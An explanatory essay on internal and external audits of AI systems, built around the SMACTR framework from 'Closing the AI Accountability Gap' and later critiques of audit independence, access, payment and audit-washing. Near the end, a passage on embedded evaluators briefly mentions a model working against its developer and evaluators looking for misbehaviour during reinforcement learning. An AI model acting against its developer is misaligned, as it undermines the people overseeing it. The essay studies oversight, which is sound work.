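# Internal and external audits of AI: the reception of "Closing the AI Accountability Gap"

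## What did the 2020 paper propose, and why put the audit inside the company?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the way people built it, against stated expectations, standards or rules. Regulators, journalists, academics, consultancies and companies' own employees audit products ranging from hiring software to facial recognition. Some of the best-known audits came from outside the companies being audited. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis systems had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposed that companies also audit their own systems before release, using a five-stage procedure called SMACTR (Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection).

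Eight of the nine authors worked at Google: Andrew Smart, Rebecca White, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru, Ben Hutchinson, Jamila Smith-Loud, Daniel Theron and Parker Barnes. Inioluwa Deborah Raji did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Google among its partners. Raji and Smart contributed equally, and the authors asked readers not to take the paper as the official position of the Partnership or its members. By the week of the conference in Barcelona, the news site VentureBeat was describing Raji as a former Partnership fellow now at the AI Now Institute. Smart had earlier worked at Honeywell Aerospace and the drug company Novartis, and on safety in aviation and medical devices, according to *Andrew Smart*, a profile from MINT Lab, where Smart is a doctoral student. The framework borrows heavily from aviation and medical device safety.

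So the proposal for company-run audits came almost entirely from employees of one company. That is a reason to read its case for insiders with some care, though they also knew what an insider gets to see.

### Who counts as an outsider

Audits are usually sorted by who does them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field that Raji co-wrote, classifies them by the auditor's contractual relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, employees examine their own organisation. An internal review at Amazon, for example, found that a hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and Amazon dropped it. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor, as HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, did with the consultancy ORCAA. A third-party auditor has no contractual tie to the organisation. The newsroom ProPublica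 carried out a third-party audit when it analysed a score meant to predict reoffending and found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

A hired consultant can count as a first, second or third party, depending on whose scheme one uses. Pymetrics, another screening company, advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written, and researchers protested in an open letter. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, keeps "second party" for customers and others with an interest in the organisation, and puts certification bodies under "third party". It treats an audit that someone performs on the organisation's own behalf as internal. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows a similar convention, and one of its examples of a third-party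 audit is a human rights assessment for which Facebook itself engaged a non-profit. But *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which Raji also co-wrote, calls any auditor with a contract "internal".

The confusion extends to law and policy. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to hire an outside auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls these third-party audits, which hardly fits its own definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out*, a research project on the same law, classes contracted auditors as second-party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models. The contractual definition seems better, if only because it depends on a fact that anyone can check.

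### The case for insiders

The first argument for internal audits is timing. Raji and colleagues point out that outside audits tend to come after a company has released a system, when it has already harmed its users. An audit during development can find the fault before it does harm.

Internal auditors also have more access than outsiders. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes the position in 2020: an outsider could send inputs to a system through its programming interface and look at the outputs, but companies often guarded training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. An employee can examine those, read the design documents and talk to the engineers. This matters because a fault may come from a decision made during development, such as the choice of dataset or of which kind of error to tolerate. The paper calls for auditors to trace a bad result back to its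 origin and then work on it with the product team.

Internal auditors can also raise concerns before launch with people who have the power to act. They can recommend changes to how the whole organisation builds software, and they can recommend abandoning a product whose risks outweigh its benefits. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" does not give them a veto.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposed internal audits that could support external ones, not replace them. An internal audit produces what the paper calls a "transparency trail" of documents, which third parties could use in their own audits if the company released them. Two years later, *Who Audits the Auditors?* reported that companies do not typically disclose the results of first-party audits.

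The point about timing is hard to dispute, but the point about access is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can be given access too. In every established audit system that Raji and her 2022 co-authors surveyed, from finance to health care, auditors had some way to see confidential material. Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies with considerable access, although most third-party auditors still have little.

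How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, across a population of 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who reported a model's response to a different input in place of the real one, and access to the model's inner layers was decisive. An outsider with plenty of queries can thus do a respectable fairness audit. However, the experiments left out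 documents and interviews, which probably give an employee the greatest advantage.

An audit also needs a standard, and AI had no agreed one in 2020. Raji and colleagues chose AI principles, the ethical commitments that a company publishes for itself. At least 63 initiatives had issued such statements by then, and critics called them vague and unenforceable. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought that principles could serve in the absence of more formal standards and that audits could begin to turn them into practice. Ordinary quality checks would not be enough, because an AI system can work as its engineers intended and still do harm, just as a power plant can run reliably while it pollutes a river. The drawback of using principles is that the company writes the standard by which its own employees judge it.

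### What the authors borrowed

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" takes much of its audit method from older industries. Aerospace supplied design checklists, traceability (the ability to follow a requirement from its source into the design) and failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. In an FMEA, engineers list the ways a system could fail and rank the failures by likelihood and severity, so they can deal with the worst ones first. The paper also gives a statistical argument for constant vigilance. Suppose each use of a system fails with some small probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is.

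Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, a running record of how they developed the product and what risks they found. They also classify risk by intended use, so the same algorithm poses a different risk when used to detect tumours than when used to detect cats. Another example came from finance, where internal auditors can typically see any record and question anyone in the firm.

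*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that the fit is imperfect, because those industries document far more than AI developers do, and AI teams work in fast, short cycles that leave less for an auditor to follow. Its authors knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. One of them, Smart, was later among those who tried it. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and Smart (2022) asked 30 practitioners for their first reactions to FMEA and a related safety method. They concluded that both could give ethical risk assessment a suitable structure, but that fitting them into the fast pace of the industry would be difficult. A further study, whose abstract appears on Google Research's *Andrew Smart* page, applied the two methods to text-to-image models and found a broad range of functional, social and ethical failures. It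 is less clear whether product teams will make time for FMEA.

### The five stages, and a photo booth

Raji and colleagues describe their audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they mean this as praise. Research on tax audits had found that companies respect the results more when auditors follow a fixed, vetted method. The paper illustrates its audit with an invented consultancy, Company X, which has five AI principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One of its invented clients, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

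In the **scoping** stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, but barely examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" insists on including independent experts and marginalised groups in the review. Little seems to be at stake with the booth, which at worst inconveniences some customers or leaves them out.

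In the **mapping** stage, the auditors chart who worked on what, review the existing records and interview the engineers, somewhat as ethnographers would, to learn about assumptions that metrics don't capture. They produce a map of the people involved, an overview of the system and a report or transcripts of the interviews. They also start the FMEA, and the booth's possible harms begin to emerge. Its smile detector will tend to fail people with autism who express emotion differently, people whose culture treats smiling more formally, and people who want a serious photograph.

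In the **Artifact Collection** stage, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist by now. Ideally the product team has already written the main ones: a datasheet, which explains where a dataset came from and what is in it, and a model card, which explains what a model is for and how it performs for different groups. If something is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. The booth's detector was trained on CelebA, a public dataset of faces. The CelebA datasheet shows a tolerable balance between women and men, but the ages skew heavily young, with 77.8% of the faces belonging to people aged 45 or under. The detector's model card notes that someone could misuse it by taking a smile as proof of good feeling.

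In the **testing** stage, the auditors feed the system inputs designed to provoke the failures on the FMEA list and record what happens. They also draw up an ethical risk chart that rates each risk high, mid or low. The rating combines the risk's likelihood, judged from the tests, with its severity, judged from the earlier assessment and interviews. In the paper's example, the booth works less well for some underrepresented groups, which endangers the fairness principle. It also handles faces, which are biometric data, so privacy is at risk.

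**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and complete the risk analysis. They and the engineers write a plan to reduce the risks. All the documents go into a design history file, which the audit team condenses into a summary report. For the booth, the remedies might include retraining the model on more varied faces and treating a smile as a pose rather than a sign of the customer's mood. The smile trigger could stay off until the customer opts in, and a notice could explain how the company stores the pictures. After these changes, Company X could approve the product.

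The second invented client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the same stages lead to a different outcome. At Scoping, the possible consequences of a poor model already include a child's death or the break-up of a family. Mapping identifies the harms from both kinds of error. False alarms overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. In Testing, the auditors run a range of user profiles through the model to check whether it has learned biased associations with race or social class. At Reflection, the authors write, the company might stall or cancel the project.

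Both cases are fictional, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works. The booth is the easier case, because every remedy is inexpensive and the client still gets a product. An internal audit would be more valuable for the screening tool, where a consultancy would have to turn down a paying client on its own staff's advice. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" does not establish how often a real company would do that. SMACTR, which others later adapted for medicine, is a procedure for people who have already decided to do an audit. The paper leaves open which systems deserve one, and how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be to be acceptable.

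### Independent of whom?

The main weakness of an internal audit is that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" admits that this makes it challenging to stay objective, and warns that audits could turn into "reputation management" if auditors are not mindful of their own and their employer's biases. It also notes that in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals the internal audit is only one part of a wider system of checks. Its account of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents similarly cautions that competing business interests can compromise safety standards.

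Having employees do the audit is in tension with a definition that Raji and colleagues quote early in the paper. The IEEE, an engineering body, defines an audit as "an independent evaluation" of whether software and the process behind it conform to rules, plans and standards. Whether an employee can provide one depends on what the employee has to be independent of.

On the looser reading, auditors only have to avoid checking their own work. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces a definition under which auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. Under the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines, internal auditors were to be independent of the function under audit "if practicable". Birhane and colleagues also accept an in-house team as auditors if it is adequately separate from the builders. SMACTR can meet this test, since "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" calls for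 a dedicated audit team, but an auditor who writes a product team's missing documents and then assesses them comes close to failing it.

A stricter reading of independence requires that the audited party have no influence over who does the audit, what they are paid, what they examine and what they publish. An employer controls all four. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" argues that an internal audit can still be valid in its own right if the auditors follow a sound, openly described method and a code of conduct. The argument has some merit, because a fixed list of documents makes it harder to skip a step unnoticed. But an employer can still choose an easy product to audit or shelve the report. By 2022 Raji was among those warning of an acute potential for conflicts of interest in audits by both employees and paid contractors.

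## Can a company audit itself?

Raji's warning about conflicts of interest comes from *Outsider Oversight*, a paper written with three Stanford researchers. In the paper's review of US policy, Raji and colleagues complain that lawmakers and regulators expect insiders to do the audits. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before Congress in 2022, listed what a company's impact assessment had to contain, and Britain's data protection regulator described in detail the graphs and calculations it wanted to see. Someone without access to the system or its builders' cooperation would struggle to supply this material.

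The 2022 paper does not withdraw the argument of the 2020 one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* had offered internal audits as a complement to external ones, and that is still the best reply to most of its critics, but it holds only if someone does the external audit. The company's own verdict is the only one available where the law requires just an internal audit.

Most critics write about internal audits in general, not about SMACTR. They object that the auditors depend on the employer they are judging, that the company chooses the standard, that the findings usually stay private, and that the auditors cannot force the company to fix problems. In 2020, Raji and colleagues admitted that auditors share an interest with their employer and acknowledged the complaint that company principles are vague. They did not list private findings or auditors' lack of enforcement power among the limitations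 of internal audits.

### Employees judging their employer

The 2020 paper treats the conflict of interest largely as a problem of viewpoint, which mindful auditors can keep in check. *Outsider Oversight* argues that even an auditor who sees a fault clearly may be unable to describe it honestly, or to change anything, if that would go against what the company wants. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. They also cite Google's treatment of researchers who criticised large language models.

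Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", together led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that Google had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. He also said the paper ignored too much relevant research to meet the company's bar for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

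The disputed paper discussed language models in general and did not audit a Google product, so this was not a failed internal audit. A single episode also cannot show how often companies punish staff for unwelcome findings. But even by Google's account, the company decided both whether its employees could publish the work under its name and when they left, and a company has the same powers over its internal auditors.

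*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which Smart co-wrote, gives a less dramatic and perhaps more typical picture. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

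The ethics staff said their colleagues were mostly friendly to their aims, but raising a problem could be risky. One man, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if something went wrong around a launch, and he had no protection. Interviewees thought the risks were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many cited Gebru's departure as evidence. Accounts of her departure differ, but it seems to have become a warning to others doing similar work.

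The sample was small, and most of these people were not auditors following a set procedure. A procedure might have helped them. One interviewee said that pressing for more caution was risky and "was not built into the process". If every product must be audited, the person who runs the audit is not choosing to make trouble. But an employer can still get rid of the whole team. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, points out that Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

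How much an internal auditor's dependence on the company matters probably varies with the audit's purpose. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who all work for BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, see a growing consensus that conflicts of interest can undermine internal audits meant to assure outsiders that a system is trustworthy or lawful. Such conflicts are less of a problem when an audit is meant to help engineers find faults, since a company that wants to know about its faults has little reason to pressure the people looking for them.

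### A standard of the company's own choosing

A company that writes its own principles tends to think first of its customers and regulators. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose developers attend to the police officers who use it, while the community whose safety is at stake may want something different. Companies and regulators also often define hate speech differently from the people it targets, and the resulting moderation tools can censor those they should protect. *Outsider Oversight* adds that internal auditors sometimes focus on what is easiest to measure. Critics had accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of promoting narrow work on fairness while diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether the product was valid.

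The 2020 framework partly addresses this. Its ethical review must include independent experts and marginalised groups, and its social impact assessment considers effects on whole communities, not just customers. A company that followed it faithfully would hear from people it might otherwise ignore, but it would still choose whom to invite and how to interpret their answers. Raji and her 2022 co-authors likewise criticise impact assessments because insiders arrange and interpret even the consultation with outsiders.

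In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu call a check against a firm's own goals an assessment, and rank it below an audit, which uses a third party's standards. By that definition, a SMACTR audit against company principles is only an assessment. They illustrate the weakness of assessments with one on privacy that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period, and some of the rulings suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law. The Commission requires an outside assessor in such settlements, so hiring an outsider does not make up for a weak standard.

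This objection is the easiest for a company to meet, because an internal auditor can use someone else's standard. The 2020 paper allows an audit to draw on external ethical expectations as well as the company's principles. Goodman and Tréhu discuss a bill in Washington, DC, that would require businesses to check their own algorithms for discrimination every year and report the results and methods to the attorney general. They thought a self-audit might be enough there because civil rights law already defines discrimination. They did not expect it to work as well for harms that are less understood or barely regulated.

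### Findings that stay inside

In 2020, Raji and colleagues presented it as an advantage that an internal audit is written for readers inside the company, and their framework does not require the company to release the audit documents. Birhane and colleagues report that internal audit teams' work on particular products rarely reaches the public. Companies occasionally publish a report with an outside consultancy instead, as Google did when Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit, examined its celebrity face recognition system before release. Goodman and Tréhu conclude that an internal audit cannot by itself produce public accountability, and that a company could use one to make the unverifiable claim that its system had met a legal or ethical standard.

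The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar view in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It considered self-assessments valuable but "unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would and other industries have found independent checks necessary. It also thought that internal evaluations were at the time more mature and robust than independent ones, and that their effect depended partly on how much management cared about them. NTIA based these judgements on public comments and existing literature, and did not test the two kinds of evaluation against each other.

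In the same document, NTIA gives an argument for secrecy, warning that pressure on firms to open themselves to outside scrutiny may discourage rigorous self-examination. A company that must publish whatever its auditors find has a reason to limit what they find. NTIA cites two industry groups for this, BSA | The Software Alliance and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members would presumably prefer not to publish. But the worry extends beyond industry. Goodman and Tréhu also think that people facing an audit may hesitate to look for problems or tell colleagues about them, and they note that a rigorous internal audit can turn up findings that expose the firm to legal liability.

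The argument is plausible, but it counts against full publication more than against outside review. The bill in Washington, DC, would send reports to the attorney general without making them public, at least at first. Lam and colleagues propose another arrangement, which they call indirect verification. The company tests its own system, an independent auditor examines the evidence and the procedures behind it against published criteria, and some of the results become public. They mention the documents that SMACTR produces as material for such a check, which is close to the complementary role the 2020 paper described. Indirect verification costs less than repeating every test, and auditors do not have to judge the quality of their own testing. But an auditor who only reads the company's evidence may end up rubber-stamping it.

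Some secrecy may therefore be justified if it helps people inside the company speak candidly. It is much harder to defend when the company also wants public credit for doing the audit.

### Who can make the company act?

SMACTR auditors can sometimes make a product team supply missing documents, but they cannot veto the product, so the framework relies on persuasion. Raji and colleagues hoped that a thorough process would win the trust of the people being audited, who would then act on the recommendations.

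The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found it hard to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and often the money, and who resisted suggestions likely to delay a launch. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead. Persuasion also depended on relationships that frequent reorganisations broke up, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

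Product teams also worked towards targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff felt pressure to answer with numbers of their own. The same intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by letting harmful activity continue than by slowing it down. He saw none that was concrete enough. Engineers who were offered tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. The 2020 paper had predicted this question but did not answer it. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

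The study also offers some support for the 2020 proposal. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, as SMACTR intends. A few described compulsory impact assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and generally liked this process. So a company can give its internal reviewers real authority if it wants to.

Defenders of internal audits can also point to Amazon, which dropped a hiring tool after its own specialists found that it was biased. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team in Edinburgh had built 500 models to score job applicants. The models learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon realised by 2015 that the scores for technical jobs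 were not gender-neutral. Its engineers removed the bias against those terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The case shows that insiders can catch a serious fault in an experimental system that outsiders don't know about. It is weaker evidence that they can stop a product their employer wants. Dastin describes no formal audit, and Amazon was giving up a tool that barely worked. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. The public learned of the tool only in 2018, from five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

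Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve the problem of enforcement either. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report, in July 2020, was scathing, and Goodman and Tréhu consider them to have been independent enough. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and the company wasn't obliged to do even that. An auditor can compel a remedy only if the company's board or the law grants the power to do so. The 2020 framework gives auditors no such power, which is a real gap, but most outside auditors don't have it either.

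### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu call it audit-washing when a firm cites a weak audit as proof that it complies with norms or laws. At worst, the audit excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. They say this often happens through self-audits without clear standards, and their example is the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which critics dismissed as "ethics washing". But Facebook had hired Business for Social Responsibility to do the assessment, so the example fits self-audits poorly and suggests that paid outsiders can provide the same cover.

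This criticism is not aimed at SMACTR, the 2020 framework, which the German Marshall Fund paper cites in support of the view that audits should be interdisciplinary and have several stages. More recent critics are blunter about internal audits in general. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, call internal auditing insufficient and say that it easily becomes "safety-washing". SMACTR's long list of required documents should make a superficial audit easier to recognise, but only for people who can see the documents.

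The AI Now Institute comes closest to criticising the 2020 paper by name. Its list of companies that have taken a leading role in AI auditing includes Google, and that entry cites a news story about the framework. The institute criticises audits of every kind, including those by outsiders. It argues that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business because audits require a process and not a particular result. Companies that control access to data also become gatekeepers for the people who investigate them, and much of the work of finding harm falls on researchers and communities with few resources. The institute also fears that audits draw attention away from firm legal limits and from whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

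SMACTR leaves some room for that last question, because its ethical review checks the intended use against ethical values and the audit can inform a decision to abandon the product. The wider claim that audits displace stronger rules is harder to establish. The institute quotes a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. This shows what industry prefers, but not that lawmakers would have passed stricter rules if nobody had proposed audits. The institute sees more value in narrow inspections by regulators, who test whether a company has broken a clearly stated rule and can also use evidence such as executives' testimony.

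## Do audits by outsiders work better?

Raji worked on external audits before she proposed internal ones. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), she and Joy Buolamwini asked whether companies named in a published audit then fix the faults it found. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study had tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph: one from IBM, one from Microsoft, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In August 2018, some months after the results came out, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

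All three named companies had improved, most of all for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst. Microsoft's error rate for these women fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon's was 31.4% and Kairos's 22.5%, about where the named companies had been before the publicity. (These are products from 2017 and 2018, so the figures say nothing about what the companies sell now.)

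This is good evidence, though not proof, that naming companies works. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed. Still, the auditors needed only to send in pictures and read the results. They also drew attention to differences in accuracy between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues in *Outsider Oversight*, the US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems but did not measure these differences until after the 2018 audit. The systems turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

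Auditors who work without a company's consent have a lot of independence but few protections. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Clearview also used a method it attributed to an outsider, the American Civil Liberties Union, to claim 100% accuracy across all demographic groups. The claim did not address the lawsuits over where Clearview got its pictures of faces.

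### What an audit system has to settle

Most established audit systems don't rely on volunteers. Raji and colleagues compared 13 of them, covering such things as company accounts, organic food and nursing homes, and sorted the choices behind them into five groups:

- **Target and scope:** whom the auditors examine, and for what.
- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditors, and how long they may keep the same client.
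- **Privileges:** what the auditors may see, and what protects them from retaliation.
- **Professional standards:** the rules for how auditors work and who may call themselves one.
- **Action afterwards:** whether anyone has to publish the findings or do something about them.

The authors recommend that auditors ask narrow questions. It is hard to determine whether a system is biased in general, but an auditor can check whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. The authors also suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help regulators decide where to look. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to complain about problems in their streets, so a regulator who relies on complaints may overlook the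 people with the worst problems.

In six of the ten systems that Raji and her co-authors loosely called third-party in 2022, the audited party selects and pays the auditor. These include audits of financial statements and safety tests of children's products. Company-paid auditors are therefore quite normal outside AI, but all six systems require the auditor to hold some form of accreditation, and two also require auditors to rotate between clients. AI auditing had no comparable safeguards at the time.

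### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits. Raji and colleagues report that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool distributed by government rather than by the firm they were auditing. The trial, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran among industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, also assigned auditors to plants at random and had some of their readings checked again. Because it tested these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to pooled payment alone.

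Evidence from other industries suggests the same. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services also tend to go easier on it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, and its fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to the accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. However, one study found that the hope of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

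Familiarity with a company can compromise an auditor's judgment even without a financial conflict of interest. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could help, but the evidence for it is mixed, because departing auditors take their knowledge of the firm with them. That loss could be serious in AI. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need significant time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform.

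None of these studies concerns AI, and a factory's emissions are easier to measure than the fairness of a hiring tool. That difference probably makes the problem worse in AI audits, since an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily when the standard is loose.

Raji and colleagues conclude that an external audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. Two audits of hiring software show how this can happen. HireVue commissioned its audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope, and announced the results through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics funded its audit and helped frame the questions, an arrangement its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

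Such an audit could mislead readers more than an internal one, because they know to discount a company's praise of itself but may take an outsider's word at face value.

### What auditors say about access

A hired outsider may get less access to the system than an employee does. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field in 2022, including 56 auditors. Of the second-party auditors, 58% reported lacking access they needed for an audit, as did 50% of third-party auditors and no first-party auditors.

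The second-party figure comes from 12 people and the third-party figure from 16, so the difference between them is not meaningful. There were only 11 first-party auditors, but the gap between none of them and about half of the others is too wide to be due to chance. This supports the 2020 paper's claim that insiders see more, and suggests that outsiders under contract with the company do not reliably see as much. However, the figures depend on what people thought they needed, and an employee with a narrow brief may not notice what is missing.

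Access doesn't guarantee that companies will act on an audit. In the same survey, 80% of auditors had seen their recommendations go unimplemented at least once. This figure doesn't show how often companies ignore advice, since a single case in a long career is enough for an auditor to be counted.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, leading AI companies began embedding some outside evaluators within the company in an attempt to combine an employee's access with an outsider's independence.

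Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an evaluator's case for embedded evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for some time, and a model that worked against its developer could already have done damage. Risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had something to gain. But the argument is sound, and close to the one Raji and colleagues made for internal audits in 2020.

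Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now had employee-like access. The six-member team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

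**Selection.** Both companies chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI agreed a scope with each of its evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which is more freedom than HireVue gave ORCAA, but it cannot decide on its own to examine a different run.

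Payment can differ between evaluators of the same company. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, though it used free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic directly pays its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore a second-party auditor with another business tie to the company it evaluates. METR has an agreement with Anthropic but receives no fee, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

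Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. Under its criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. When it announced the Accenture deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. The trial in Gujarat tested roughly that reform. Accenture is huge and could probably survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but the evidence on auditors with other business to protect is a reason to be wary.

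OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises a similar question. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and the main audience for its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but Goodfire is still in an odd position, evaluating a company that might one day buy it.

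Access seems to be broader at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR had less evidence for an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied on a copy of a risk report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's use of the draft as evidence shows one way internal and external audits can support each other.

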